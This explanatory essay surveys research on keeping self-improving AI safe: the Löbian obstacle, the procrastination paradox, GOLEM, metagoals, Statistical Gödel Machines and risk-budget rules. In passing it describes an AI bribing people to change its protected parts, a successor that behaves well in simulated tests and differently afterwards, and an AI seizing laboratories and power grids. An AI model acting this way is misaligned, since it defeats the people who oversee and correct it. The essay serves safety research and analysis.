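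Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. For example, in one mathematical game, a player cuts heads off a hydra that grows new ones according to fixed rules. The player always wins eventually, whatever order they cut the heads off in. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for any given height of hydra but not for all heights at once. Adding the axiom that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true makes the general proof possible. An AI that gave up this axiom when rewriting itself could no longer justify a plan that depended on the general result.

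### The procrastination paradox

Giving the AI more trust in its successors creates the opposite problem. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an AI whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in the same situation at the next step. The AI reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so waiting does no harm. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

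An AI that uses ZFC avoids the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. It cannot prove that its later self's proofs are true, so it cannot justify waiting, and it presses the button. Any remedy for the obstacle must therefore let the AI trust a good successor enough to approve it, but not so much that it leaves everything to that successor.

An AI with too much trust could treat DEFEND the same way, always leaving the vaccine to a later version, though Fallenstein and Soares do not discuss pandemics. Its successors would all be safe in the sense that none of them did any harm, but the outside risk would remain.

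A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, doubted that the paradox could arise in practice. The AI's reasoning has no starting point, because every version relies on the next. If the chain of successors has to end, the last version has no successor to rely on and presses the button. This is a good reply when there is a known deadline, such as the date by which a vaccine must be ready, but it is less helpful if the AI has no fixed lifespan, since designers who want it to tile do not want the chain to end.

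### Partial remedies and their costs

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first remedy, each system in an infinite sequence trusts the next, so *T*₀ trusts *T*₁, *T*₁ trusts *T*₂, and so on. This fails on its own because adding one to every level number turns a proof in *T*₀ into a proof in *T*₁. *T*₀ would therefore trust its own proofs, and Löb's theorem would apply again.

To prevent this, the design attaches a condition to each step. Any proof can be encoded as a number. *T*ₙ trusts *T*ₙ₊₁ only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a slightly smaller version of ZFC. Checking a single number is easy, so every actual rewrite can go ahead. To prove that every number passes, the AI would have to prove that ZF is consistent, which its weaker base system cannot do. The AI therefore cannot complete the argument that would make it trust itself.

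The drawback is that the AI comes to believe that ZF is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false. It can prove that it would contradict itself if every number passed the test, so it concludes that some number fails, and a failure would mean that ZF is inconsistent. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong which shows that other constructions have a similar problem. In any infinite series of systems that extend Peano arithmetic, if each proves that everything the next one proves is true, then every system in the series proves something false about the ordinary whole numbers.

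The second remedy, *parametric polymorphism*, uses a number *k* whose value the AI does not know. The AI proves that an action is safe for the next *k* steps. If its successor proves that one of its own actions is safe for *k* steps, the AI can conclude that the action is safe for *k* − 1 steps, provided *k* is greater than zero. People outside the system can interpret *k* as any number, such as a billion. According to *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the AI never discovers anything about *k*, so it never has to stop building successors. However, the guarantee covers only an unspecified number of steps, and it is unclear what it would mean for a real AI to believe in *k*.

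Attempts to implement this in software have not got far. In *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Creighton (2019) interviewed Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind whose team tried to implement a version of the idea in a toy environment and have a computer check every detail. Kumar described proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection as a massive undertaking. His team built much of the necessary infrastructure and learned more about what the proof and a prototype would require.

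Fallenstein and Soares favour a third remedy, which limits the kind of statement the AI takes on trust. Fallenstein had found an infinite series of systems that prove only true things. Each system can prove that a claim of the form "at every time *t*, this checkable condition holds" is true if the next system proves it. The condition might be "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world". An AI using this series can justify an unlimited number of rewrites without believing anything false.

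The restriction lets the AI trust a successor's proof that it will do no harm, but not its proof that it will help some day. "The AI never destroys the world" has the right form, but "the AI eventually stops the pandemic" does not, because no amount of waiting would show that it was false. The restriction also rules out the procrastination paradox. Adding a deadline gives many useful goals the right form, since anyone can check after ten years whether a vaccine was ready within ten years.

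Fallenstein and Soares also fit a much broader kind of goal into this form. They give each time step a value between 0 and 1 and a weight, and the weights shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. After any number of steps, the AI knows the most that all later steps could add. It can therefore break the claim "this action is at least as good in total as the default" into an endless list of comparisons, each of which it can settle with a finite calculation. If each step of delay cut the value of pressing the button by a tenth, pressing now would be worth 1 and waiting at most 0.9, so the AI would have no valid argument for waiting.

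But shrinking weights are a problem for anyone worried about existential risk, because much of what extinction would destroy lies far in the future. If the weight falls by 1% a year, a year of human life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/23,000 as much as a year now. The method also assumes that a computer could in principle calculate what happens in the AI's environment. Fallenstein and Soares present the method as a partial solution and leave a fully satisfying one as an open problem.

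### Steinhardt's easily verified rewrites

Steinhardt doubted that an AI would need to overcome Löb's theorem. In the discussion under *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, he pointed out that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without doing so. Engineers also routinely prove facts about programs, even though no general method can do so for every program.

He illustrated his alternative with a simple program that repeats three steps. A function called chooseAction picks an action, a second function works out the resulting state of the world, and a third calculates how good that state is. Before replacing chooseAction with a new function, chooseAction2, the AI must show that after some point the new function will always do better than the old one.

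Steinhardt agreed that this would be very hard to decide for two arbitrary functions, and probably impossible in general. But the AI can design chooseAction2 to be easier to check. It could divide all possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, and record a transition from one group to another whenever some state in the first could lead to some state in the second. The AI would then need to reason only about a finite diagram, which a computer can search completely.

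The puppy's box is a convenient illustration, though Steinhardt did not use it. Suppose the arm starts far from the button, and the AI is checking whether a new motor routine could ever make the arm press it.

| Where the arm is now | Where the old routine can take it next | Where the new routine can take it next |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the button | Far, near | Far, near |
| Near the button | Far, near, pressing | Far, near |
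| Pressing the button | Pressing | Pressing |

With the old routine, the arm can move from far to near and then press the button, but with the new one, no sequence of moves leads from the starting position to the button, so the AI can approve it. The method sometimes rejects safe routines, a loss Steinhardt was willing to tolerate. This happens because the table lists "near" as leading to "pressing" if even one position near the button would allow a press, even if the arm never takes up that position.

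### Fallenstein's millionth successor

Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work started from the requirement that each rewrite come with a proof. Her worry was that the AI could not approve the kind of rewrite that self-improvement most needs, not that it would reject a few safe rewrites because it could not verify them.

She asked Steinhardt to imagine a series of a million AIs, each of which builds the next. The millionth AI will use design principles that nobody understands today, and its builder will be much more intelligent than the first AI. Neither the designers nor the first AI can check the millionth AI's code in detail. They can argue only that it must be safe because the 999,999th AI builds only safe AIs, which is true because its own builder did the same, and so on back to the first. The first AI needs to be able to make this argument too before it can approve the second, and Löb's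 theorem is an obstacle to that.

Fallenstein thought that Steinhardt already relied on this reasoning. Steinhardt considered his own proposal safe because the AI would accept only rewrites with a proof of safety, yet he did not think the AI needed to reason the same way about its successor. Steinhardt was not sure that he would use such an argument. More broadly, he objected that MIRI's case was very abstract and lacked concrete examples, while his experience in AI and program verification suggested the opposite. Fallenstein answered that she could describe simple logical AIs that faced the obstacle but not a realistic one, because nobody knew how to build a general AI.

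Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on a probabilistic approach to the problem, took a position between them. He thought Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of his result, but that researchers still had no formal account of an AI that reasons "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He thought this was worth understanding whether or not people find such reasoning easy.

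Steinhardt thought there was probably a form of reasoning, closer to human reasoning than to formal logic, that would avoid Löb's theorem and still be safe enough for self-modification. Fallenstein thought this was possible but not very likely, and did not expect AI researchers to find it by accident. Both agreed that this was where their views differed.

A compromise that neither of them proposed is for people to write a fixed checking program and prove, using all of ordinary mathematics, that it never passes a dangerous AI. The program would pass an AI only if the AI had a finite diagram in which no dangerous state is reachable and its code installed only successors that pass the same check. Every later version would then be safe for the reason Fallenstein gave. No version would have to prove that its own proof system is sound, because it would only run the checker, which people had already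 verified.

The drawback is that the checker could never improve. Even if the 999,999th AI had far better ways of establishing safety, it would still have to describe its successor in a diagram that today's program could process, or the successor would be blocked. Steinhardt's method therefore works best for modest changes, and Fallenstein's objection is strongest for the large improvements that an AI might need to stop a catastrophe.

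### Later judgements

MIRI's researchers studied proofs because they expected similar problems to arise for other kinds of reasoning. They never expected a real AI to work only by proving theorems, and in a 2016 reply to reviewers, published by Open Philanthropy, they wrote that the systems they had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do.

Reasoning with probabilities may remove the Löbian obstacle, but it does not guarantee that an AI trusts its successors to the right degree. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to AIs that reason this way, and they sketch tiling results for AIs that maximise expected utility. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system designed by Christiano and colleagues to avoid the obstacle is subject to the procrastination paradox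 in almost the same form as logical systems are.

Abram Demski has continued to work on tiling but has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough and rely on less suspicious solutions. He also thinks it is a mistake to demand a proof that every action is safe, and would rather prove safety properties of the whole system. He still expects reasoning related to Löb's theorem to be useful for understanding how AIs could cooperate.

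Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that nobody should build superintelligent AI with current methods. The book's website has a page titled *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, which answers "No." It argues that proving a superintelligence would be good is probably impossible even in principle, because the proof could always rest on a mistake about how the real world works. It adds that even if people could obtain such a proof, doing so would probably not be worthwhile, since society is right to take justified risks. The page objects to superintelligence because the danger is extreme, not because some small risk remains.

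### Proofs about code and proofs about the world

The website gives a computer-security example of how a proof can fail. Suppose someone proves from a computer's circuit diagram that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. In a rowhammer attack, the program rapidly changes the cells on either side, and the resulting electromagnetic disturbance alters the protected cell. The proof is logically valid, but it wrongly assumes that the computer's transistors behave ideally.

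Fallenstein had made a similar distinction in the MIRI interview. An AI could prove how its program would behave on an ideal computer, then use error correction and probabilities to argue that a real computer would almost certainly behave the same way. Fallenstein expected it to prove things about all its own components, but not about outside objects such as chairs. For an image-recognition routine, it might prove that the routine always finishes within a certain time, or that it works under assumptions that have held in very many cases, but not that it recognises every object correctly.

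Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly and takes a great deal of human labour. Fallenstein replied that an AI would not tire of the tedious parts, and that designers could build it to think about code in a form that translates easily into proofs. This would make proofs about code easier to produce, but it would not help with claims about the outside world, where the axioms themselves may be false.

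This limits how far a solution to the Löbian obstacle could answer the blocking objection. In the pandemic example, the own risk of REWRITE, THEN DEFEND is 2%, with about one percentage point from the rewrite and one from the defence. If a proof removed the rewrite's share, the option's total risk would fall from 5% to 4%. But a constraint that required proof of no catastrophe would still reject the option, because the successor could mishandle a laboratory and no proof about its code can exclude that. The AI would keep waiting, at a total risk of 20%.

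The designers could require proofs only about the AI's code. The AI could then rewrite itself and defend against the pandemic, but the constraint would no longer stop it from choosing SEIZE CONTROL, which may not require changing its code. Another safeguard would have to limit its actions in the world.

They could also ask for a proof about probabilities, such as a proof that the AI has at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe according to a particular model of the world. An AI can prove this because, once the model is fixed, the chance can be calculated. The verifier in Fallenstein and Soares works this way, since the expected values in its proofs already include nearly everything the AI assumes about its environment. Under such a requirement, the AI could approve DEFEND.

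The guarantee would be only as reliable as the model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model omits a hazard, such as a faulty air filter in the laboratory, that would raise the true risk from 1% to 30%. The overall risk is then about 2.5%, even if every step of the proof is correct. Reducing it would require evidence about the filter.

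## Can tests and a limit on total risk replace proof?

Engineers who suspect that an air filter is faulty run it and measure what gets through, rather than trying to prove that it works. An AI could test its rewrites of itself in the same way and install a successor when the evidence favours it. This would avoid the Löbian obstacle, because the AI would no longer have to prove anything about its successor's proofs.

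### GOLEM and its parts

Goertzel (2014) proposes a design of this kind in *GOLEM*, short for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. Designers could wrap the architecture around many different AI systems. Goertzel argues informally that it could let an AI become far more intelligent while keeping its original goals, a property he calls steadfastness. He had described the parts in a blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010). The title comes from a friend's remark that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent, who watches from outside and keeps nagging it about its goals.

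| Part | What it does | Can the AI replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Program | Controls what the AI does | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely a program is to lead to each possible future | Yes |
| Historical Repository | Stores the AI's past states and actions, and information about its surroundings | Its structure stays fixed |
| Tester | Checks how well a Predictor would have forecast the recorded past | No |
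| Goal Evaluator | Scores how well each possible future meets the goal | No |
| Metaprogram | Runs the search, shares out computing time and installs the winners | No |

The last column follows Goertzel's later summary in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), which lists the parts that designers might keep fixed.

A rewrite begins when the Searcher finds a candidate to replace the Operating Program. The Predictor estimates the probability of each future the candidate might cause, and the Goal Evaluator scores those futures. The Metaprogram combines these probabilities and scores into an expected score. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of a future worth 1 and a 10% chance of a future worth 0. Its expected score is 0.9, so it would replace a current program that scores 0.85.

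The Searcher and Predictor can improve too. The Metaprogram evaluates a new Searcher by the quality of the programs it finds, and a new Predictor by the Tester's report on how well it would have predicted past events.

GOLEM relies on forecasts of outcomes, which are much easier to obtain than a proof about every act. Its Predictor does not need to foresee everything a smarter successor will do, just as someone who knows a chess program's record can be confident that it will beat a beginner without being able to predict a single move.

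But the Tester can check a Predictor only against past events, which don't include human extinction. Two Predictors might agree about everything except the chance that a certain laboratory will cause a catastrophe. One puts it at zero, and the other at one in a thousand each year. After ten years without a catastrophe, the first Predictor will have given that outcome a probability of 100%, and the second about 99%. The Tester would rate the first slightly higher, even if the second is right.

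A program that is much more intelligent than its predecessors also takes the AI into situations unlike those in the repository. The Predictor's record is then weak evidence of how well it will forecast, and these are the situations where a mistake would matter most.

Goertzel was more concerned about the Goal Evaluator. The goal it applies includes keeping GOLEM's structure, so a program that planned to dismantle that structure would score badly. Goertzel conjectured that someone could prove the AI would keep its structure if the Goal Evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware. He began a proof but did not finish it.

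He also conceded that the design shifts most of the problem to the Goal Evaluator, which has to keep giving good advice as the world changes. If designers built the Goal Evaluator the same way, it would need its own parent, and the series would have to end with something built differently, perhaps a person or a piece of fixed code.

GOLEM has no rule against own risk, so it would not be stuck in the pandemic example. If the Goal Evaluator scored only human survival and the Predictor was accurate, GOLEM would choose REWRITE, THEN DEFEND, which has a total risk of 5%. If the Predictor instead estimated the risk of SEIZE CONTROL at 4% when it was really 18%, GOLEM would choose SEIZE CONTROL.

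### Goals that change more and more slowly

By 2024 Goertzel no longer believed that fixed parts could reliably protect an AI's goals. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) lists the usual protections, which include making some of the AI's code unchangeable, adding guardrails, and having AIs guard one another. Goertzel expects none of them to work at or above the human level. He thinks an AI's adaptable parts would often find ways around the fixed ones, and the AI could ask, bribe or bargain with people or other machines to change what it could not change itself. He does not mention GOLEM in this passage, but GOLEM's Tester and Metaprogram are fixed parts of the kind he describes.

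His replacement is a *metagoal*, a goal about how the AI's other goals may change. The simplest one tells the AI to make each change in its goals smaller than the last. Write *G*(*t*) for the goals at time *t*, *N* for the time between changes, and *d* for a measure of how much two sets of goals differ. The metagoal requires

*d*(*G*(*t* + *N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* × *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t* − *N*)),

where *c* is a fixed number less than 1.

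This limits the total change as well as each step. If the first change has size 1 and *c* is 0.9, later changes have sizes of at most 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. Together with the first change, they add up to less than 10 however long the AI runs. With *c* at 0.5, the total is less than 2.

Goertzel expects that in real systems, chance events in the AI's surroundings and in its own thinking would keep disturbing its goals, so the changes would settle at some small size instead of shrinking to zero. The limit on their total would then no longer hold, because small changes that never stop can add up to a large one unless they happen to cancel out.

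A second family of metagoals allows the goals to keep changing, but only at a moderate pace. In the more elaborate versions, the metagoal itself and the measure *d* can also change gradually. Goertzel also suggests that an AI could let its goals develop when conditions look favourable and keep them fixed when conditions are too uncertain. His mathematics comes from theorems about processes that settle into a stable state, but he only sketches the proofs, and he warns that the approach is unlikely to give absolute guarantees.

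Metagoals restrict only how an AI's goals change, so they leave it free to reduce outside risks. For example, a metagoal would allow a rewrite that taught the AI more biology without changing its goals. But an AI that started with slightly wrong goals could satisfy the metagoal by keeping them. Metagoals also do not help the AI discover whether a particular rewrite would change its goals, so it needs to test for that.

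### Systems that test their own edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that Clune helped to design, replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark scores. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the system as searching among self-modified coding agents, evaluating them on benchmarks and archiving them.

A benchmark score depends partly on luck, so a new version may beat the old one on fifty questions and be no better in general. If an AI tries enough useless edits, some will look like improvements, and installing them can undo earlier progress.

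*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that limits how often this happens. The system, SGM, first screens a proposed edit using little compute. If the edit looks promising, SGM freezes the current and edited versions, runs both on fresh examples and records the difference in their scores on each example, a number *X* between −1 and 1. It keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at 1, and multiplies it by (1 + *λX*) after each example, where *λ* is a fraction chosen in advance.

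This works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and keeps betting that the new version will do better. If the new version is no better on average, the bets are fair at best, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the gambler's chance of ever reaching forty dollars to at most one in forty. SGM can therefore install the edit when the evidence reaches 40, with at most a 2.5% chance of accepting an edit that does not help. It can check the evidence after every example because the limit covers the chance of reaching 40 at any point.

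SGM limits mistakes over the AI's whole life by dividing an error budget among the tests. One way to divide a budget of 5% is to allow the *k*th test an error of 5%/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many tests there are. Each test therefore requires more evidence than the one before. The evidence must reach 40 on the first test, 120 on the second and 2,200 on the tenth.

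Wu and colleagues tested this on a small numerical problem where they knew the true effect of every edit. A program estimated the areas under 36 curves, and each edit changed how finely it divided them. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposed edits each. With the quick screening alone, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one edit that did not help, while none did with SGM. The program's final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but SGM needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons.

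The results give less support to the lifetime budget itself. A simpler rule that allowed each test a 5% error rate also made no mistakes, at slightly lower cost. In simulations with noisier edits, the budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were edits that had no effect, and it led to lower scores because it rejected more of the useful edits.

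Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier with SGM. The first proposed version beat its parent by 11.9 percentage points over 25,000 comparisons, and SGM installed it. The second had scored 0.4 points higher during development, but fresh comparisons showed no gain, so SGM kept the first. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on a real learning system, but two decisions are too few to show how often it makes mistakes.

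SGM may not edit the evaluator, the test data or the record of the error budget. These lie in a protected layer, and any change to that layer needs a separate justification. Goertzel's 2024 doubts about fixed parts therefore apply to them too.

### The cost of a strict error limit

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) compared two versions of SGM, which use different formulas to judge the evidence, with three other ways of accepting edits, including their own, TRUST. The AI could change its prompts, memory, tools and workflow, but not the underlying language model. They tested each method with two language models on three benchmarks of reading and programming, which made six settings. In each setting, they ran each method five times, for 30 rounds each time. The table gives averages over the six settings.

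| Method | Gain in score (points) | Accepted edits that did not help | Helpful edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE (limits errors in each round separately) | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

Both versions of SGM kept the AI safe from bad edits by leaving it almost unchanged. The first never accepted an edit, and the second accepted three out of as many as 900 proposals across all its runs.

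One of Wu and colleagues' formulas suggests why. In a test with 200 examples and a 5% error allowance, a new version must beat the old one by more than 17 points to pass. The tenth attempt under a shared 5% budget must win by about 28 points. Few single edits raise the score that much. Gao and colleagues had 200 validation examples for each benchmark, while Wu and colleagues could draw 25,000 comparisons for each decision about their image classifier.

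TRUST avoids the freeze by limiting the share of accepted edits that are mistakes, rather than the chance of making any mistake at all, as SGM does. Each good edit it accepts therefore adds some room for error later. A language model also assesses each proposal and sets how much of the remaining error budget to use on it, and the guarantee holds even if its assessments are poor.

But the guarantee is loose. Gao and colleagues set the permitted share at 30% and counted an edit as a mistake only if it lowered the true score by 10 points or more. The guarantee would allow a long series of edits that each lowered the score by 9 points, although nothing like this happened in the experiments. Wu and colleagues mention a similar danger in earlier work on medical software, where regulators who accept each update as "not much worse" can end up with a much worse product.

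Limiting the share of mistakes makes sense when the AI can recover from them. But if one of a hundred rewrites leads to extinction, the share is only 1%, well within TRUST's allowance. A limit for existential risk has to cover the chance of even one such rewrite. SGM's limit does, and it brought improvement nearly to a halt.

### What a clean test record can certify

All these tests measure average performance, which can improve while a rare danger gets worse. Suppose a rewrite makes an AI better at nearly everything but causes a disaster on one task in a million. A test with 25,000 tasks would have only a 2.5% chance of including even one such task. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses.

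An AI could instead test for the disaster directly by running the successor many times in a simulation and counting failures. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, the AI can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

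Three hundred error-free trials therefore support an upper limit of 1%, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million error-free trials. For the 2,000 runs in which SGM made no mistakes, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.15%. Wu and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula and report 0.19%.

Running three million trials may be practical for a sorting routine, but it is harder for a successor meant to run laboratories for ten years. The trials must also resemble real use, and people cannot run them in the real world because one failure could kill everyone. A successor that could tell a simulation from real use might behave well in every trial and differently afterwards.

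### How errors add up over many rewrites

Even an excellent test leaves some chance of error, and small independent chances add up over many rewrites, as they did for Fallenstein's emulation. Yudkowsky argued that designers who settle for a method they think has a 40% chance of working will never notice that such errors make failure almost certain.

An error rate of one in a million was hopeless for the emulation, and one in a billion is still poor. Over a billion rewrites, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63%. If each rewrite had to be tested separately, supporting that rate would take about three billion failure-free trials per rewrite.

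The total risk can stay small if the chance of failure keeps falling with each rewrite. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work on tiling, one participant pointed out that failure chances of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on add up to less than 2% (about 1.1%), however many rewrites follow. Another asked why the chances should fall like this, and thought it would take outside help over a long time.

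There is some reason to hope for this improvement, since a more intelligent AI should be better at checking its own work. But its rewrites will also be more ambitious and harder to check. Testing alone cannot provide the improvement for long, because the number of trials needed without a failure grows tenfold with each rewrite, from about 300 for the first to 300 billion for the tenth.

### Steinhardt's risk score

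In the same online discussion, Steinhardt suggested a different way to stop errors from adding up. An AI would keep a score that combines the risk to humanity with what the AI has learned about the world and what people want. It could take an action only if the score was not expected to rise. The AI could still take risks, but each would have to be balanced by the prospect of learning something that made later risks smaller.

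A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises in expectation. The evidence total in SGM is a supermartingale whenever the new version is no better than the old one, and the limit on Steinhardt's score comes from the same inequality.

Let *S*ₜ be the score after *t* steps. Assume three things about it:

1. The score is never negative.
2. If a catastrophe happens, the score is then at least 1.
3. Whatever has happened so far, the expected value of the next score is no higher than the present one.

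Now follow the score for *n* steps, but stop the clock if a catastrophe happens. By the third assumption, the expected score at the end is at most *S*₀, the score at the start. This expected score is an average over all the ways things could go. The cases with a catastrophe contribute at least their probability times 1, and the other cases contribute at least zero. So

P(catastrophe within *n* steps) ≤ expected final score ≤ *S*₀.

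Since *n* could be any number, the chance of *ever* reaching a catastrophe is also at most *S*₀. An AI that starts with a score of 0.05 and actually obeys the rule has at most a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even over a billion rewrites.

For example, suppose the score is 5% and the AI is considering a rewrite with a 1% chance of immediate catastrophe. The rewrite would use up 1 of the 5 percentage points, so the AI may go ahead only if surviving the rewrite would lower its score to at most 4/99, or about 4.04%.

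An experiment that is safe in itself can still have an unwelcome result. If it is equally likely to lower the score to 2% or raise it to 8%, the average is still 5%, so the rule allows it. A bad result leaves the AI in a worse position, but the 5% limit still describes its chances at the start.

An AI could not get round this rule by dividing a large rewrite into many small ones, as it could with a cap on each act, because every piece draws on the same score. It could take five steps with a 1% risk each, for a combined risk of 4.9%. The highest permitted score would fall from 5% to about 4.0%, 3.1%, 2.1%, 1.1% and then 0.1%, so a sixth step would break the rule.

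### Does the score solve anything?

Fallenstein worked through the idea with the example of an intergalactic civilisation that wants to survive for ever. It controls some fraction of the universe's resources, and if the fraction ever reaches zero, the civilisation is finished. If it finds a strategy under which the fraction never falls in expectation, then its chance of surviving for ever is at least the fraction it has now. A civilisation with 90% of the resources would have at least a 90% chance. (Steinhardt's score would be the fraction it does not control.)

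But she did not think this helped, because everyone already wanted an AI whose failures did not add up, and the mathematics describes such an AI without explaining how to build one. She called it a restatement of the problem. Steinhardt accepted that it might be one in a sense, but thought a good restatement was valuable because it suggested things to try, such as his rule about balancing risk with information.

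The AI needs to know that each step keeps the expected score from rising. Yudkowsky asked what would guarantee this and did not see where to begin. Tests could do so only if every trial took place under the same conditions, because otherwise "every context shift breaks the guarantee". A self-improving AI changes its own conditions whenever it succeeds, since a successor with new abilities will meet new situations.

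Wu and colleagues, who have a working system, say much the same about their own method. They write that when conditions change, someone needs a new argument that the tests are still valid, and that dividing time into periods with separate error budgets does not solve the problem.

A further difficulty shows why Fallenstein's objection is serious. The most obvious score is the AI's own estimate of the probability that a catastrophe will ever happen. This estimate is never negative, and it is 1 if a catastrophe happens. It also never rises in expectation, but this is true whatever the AI does, as long as the AI reasons consistently and takes its own plans into account.

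Suppose the AI puts the risk at 20% and will learn tomorrow whether a vaccine works. If it thinks the news is equally likely to lower its estimate to 10% or raise it to 30%, the average is still 20%. If the average were anything else, the AI should already have changed its estimate. An AI with a reckless plan that has a 90% chance of killing everyone would start with a score of 90% and expect it to stay there. The rule would permit the plan at every step, and the theorem would guarantee only that the risk was no higher than 90%.

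The designers therefore have to define the score differently, perhaps with a formula based on measured error rates, untested components and how much the AI does not know. A limit on this score can rule out reckless steps, because such steps could raise it. But nothing guarantees that the score gives a true limit on the risk. Someone has to show that the score reaches 1 before any catastrophe, including kinds nobody has thought of, and that the AI's forecasts of the score are accurate.

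Steinhardt recognised part of this. He wanted the AI to calculate its expectations from probabilities that people had reason to think were well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

Small errors in these forecasts bring back the problem the score was meant to solve. Suppose the AI believes that the expected score never rises, but it actually rises by a tiny amount *e* at each step. The same derivation then gives a limit of *S*₀ + *ne* after *n* steps. If *e* is one in a billion, the limit after a billion rewrites is *S*₀ + 1, which is too high to limit the risk. The AI's calibration would have to be better than one part in a billion, or improve over time, and the AI would face the same shortage of trials as before.

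### Outside risk and the starting score

Steinhardt did not discuss how his rule should treat dangers that the AI did not create. To limit the total risk to humanity, the score has to include these dangers, so the AI starts with a high score in a dangerous world.

In the fictitious pandemic, the total risk under WAIT is 20%. Suppose the score starts at 20% and the designers add no other limit. The expected scores are 20% for WAIT, 9% for DEFEND, 5% for REWRITE, THEN DEFEND and 18% for SEIZE CONTROL. None is higher than 20%, so the rule permits all four. It allows both good options, but it also allows the AI to seize control of the world's laboratories and power grids.

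Designers who dislike this could require a lower starting score. At 4%, the rule forbids everything, so the AI waits, just as it did under a 4% cap on total risk. A starting score of 6% would permit only REWRITE, THEN DEFEND, which is the best option. But to choose 6%, the designers would need to know roughly how much risk that option leaves, which is what they wanted the AI to work out.

Designers could have the score count only the risk that the AI itself causes. The limit could then start low, at 5% for example, whatever state the world was in. But the AI could use up this limit, as it could the lifetime risk budget that Tarsney rejects. It would then have to stand by during the next pandemic unless it could offset the risk of acting.

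Statisticians call a milder form of this freeze "alpha-death", after the symbol for a test's permitted error. As the remaining error allowance shrinks, the tests require so much evidence that few edits can pass. Wu and colleagues prove that if the error allowances add up to a finite total and the strength of evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, the AI will accept only finitely many edits and then never change again. The AI can avoid this by collecting stronger evidence over time, if it has the resources.

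The AI could also restart with a fresh budget, but Wu and colleagues warn that without a separate argument this gives up the original lifetime guarantee. Suppose people use a score that includes outside risk, start it at 5%, and then discover a new disease with a 20% chance of killing everyone. Keeping the old limit may block the AI's attempts to fight the disease, but raising it to about 25% lets the AI take risks that they had meant to rule out. The choice depends on whether the 20% estimate is right, and because such an event has never happened, there is no record of similar forecasts to check it against.

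## Can the constraint compare acting with not acting?

The simplest way to unblock the AI is to replace the fixed limit with a comparison. Under a *no-worse-than-default rule*, the AI may take an action or install a rewrite if total existential risk would then be no higher than under the default action:

P(catastrophe, given the action) ≤ P(catastrophe, given the default action).

In the puppy's burning box, the arm may now reach for the extinguisher, because the reach has a 2% chance of killing the puppy and staying still has a 60% chance. Without a fire, staying still would carry almost no risk, so the rule would forbid a reach with the same 2% chance. The limit depends on the risk of staying still, so nobody has to pick a number. The rule always allows the default action, since it cannot be worse than itself.

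### An AI that must match its default

MIRI's researchers studied a formal relative of this rule. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, describes a "meliorizing" AI, meaning one that departs from a fallback policy only for something it can prove to be at least as good. (A policy gives an action for each thing the AI might observe.) The AI has the suggester and verifier from Fallenstein and Soares's design. After an observation *o*, the verifier allows an action *a* only with a valid proof that

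E[*U* | *o*, do(*a*)] ≥ E[*U* | *o*, do(fallback)].

Here *U* measures how good the outcome is, and E is the expected value. Soares does not discuss existential risk, but if *U* is 1 when humanity avoids catastrophe and 0 when it doesn't, the expected value is one minus the total risk, and the formula becomes the no-worse-than-default rule with a proof attached.

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The AI is one point in it, with arrows coming in from what it observes and going out to what it influences. If it can influence a point that could hold another AI, it can build a successor there. To approve one, it is enough to prove four things:

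1. The successor is meliorizing too, so it either follows its own fallback policy or has a proof that its action is at least as good.
2. The successor's fallback is at least as good as the AI's own.
3. The successor's proofs about such comparisons are reliable.
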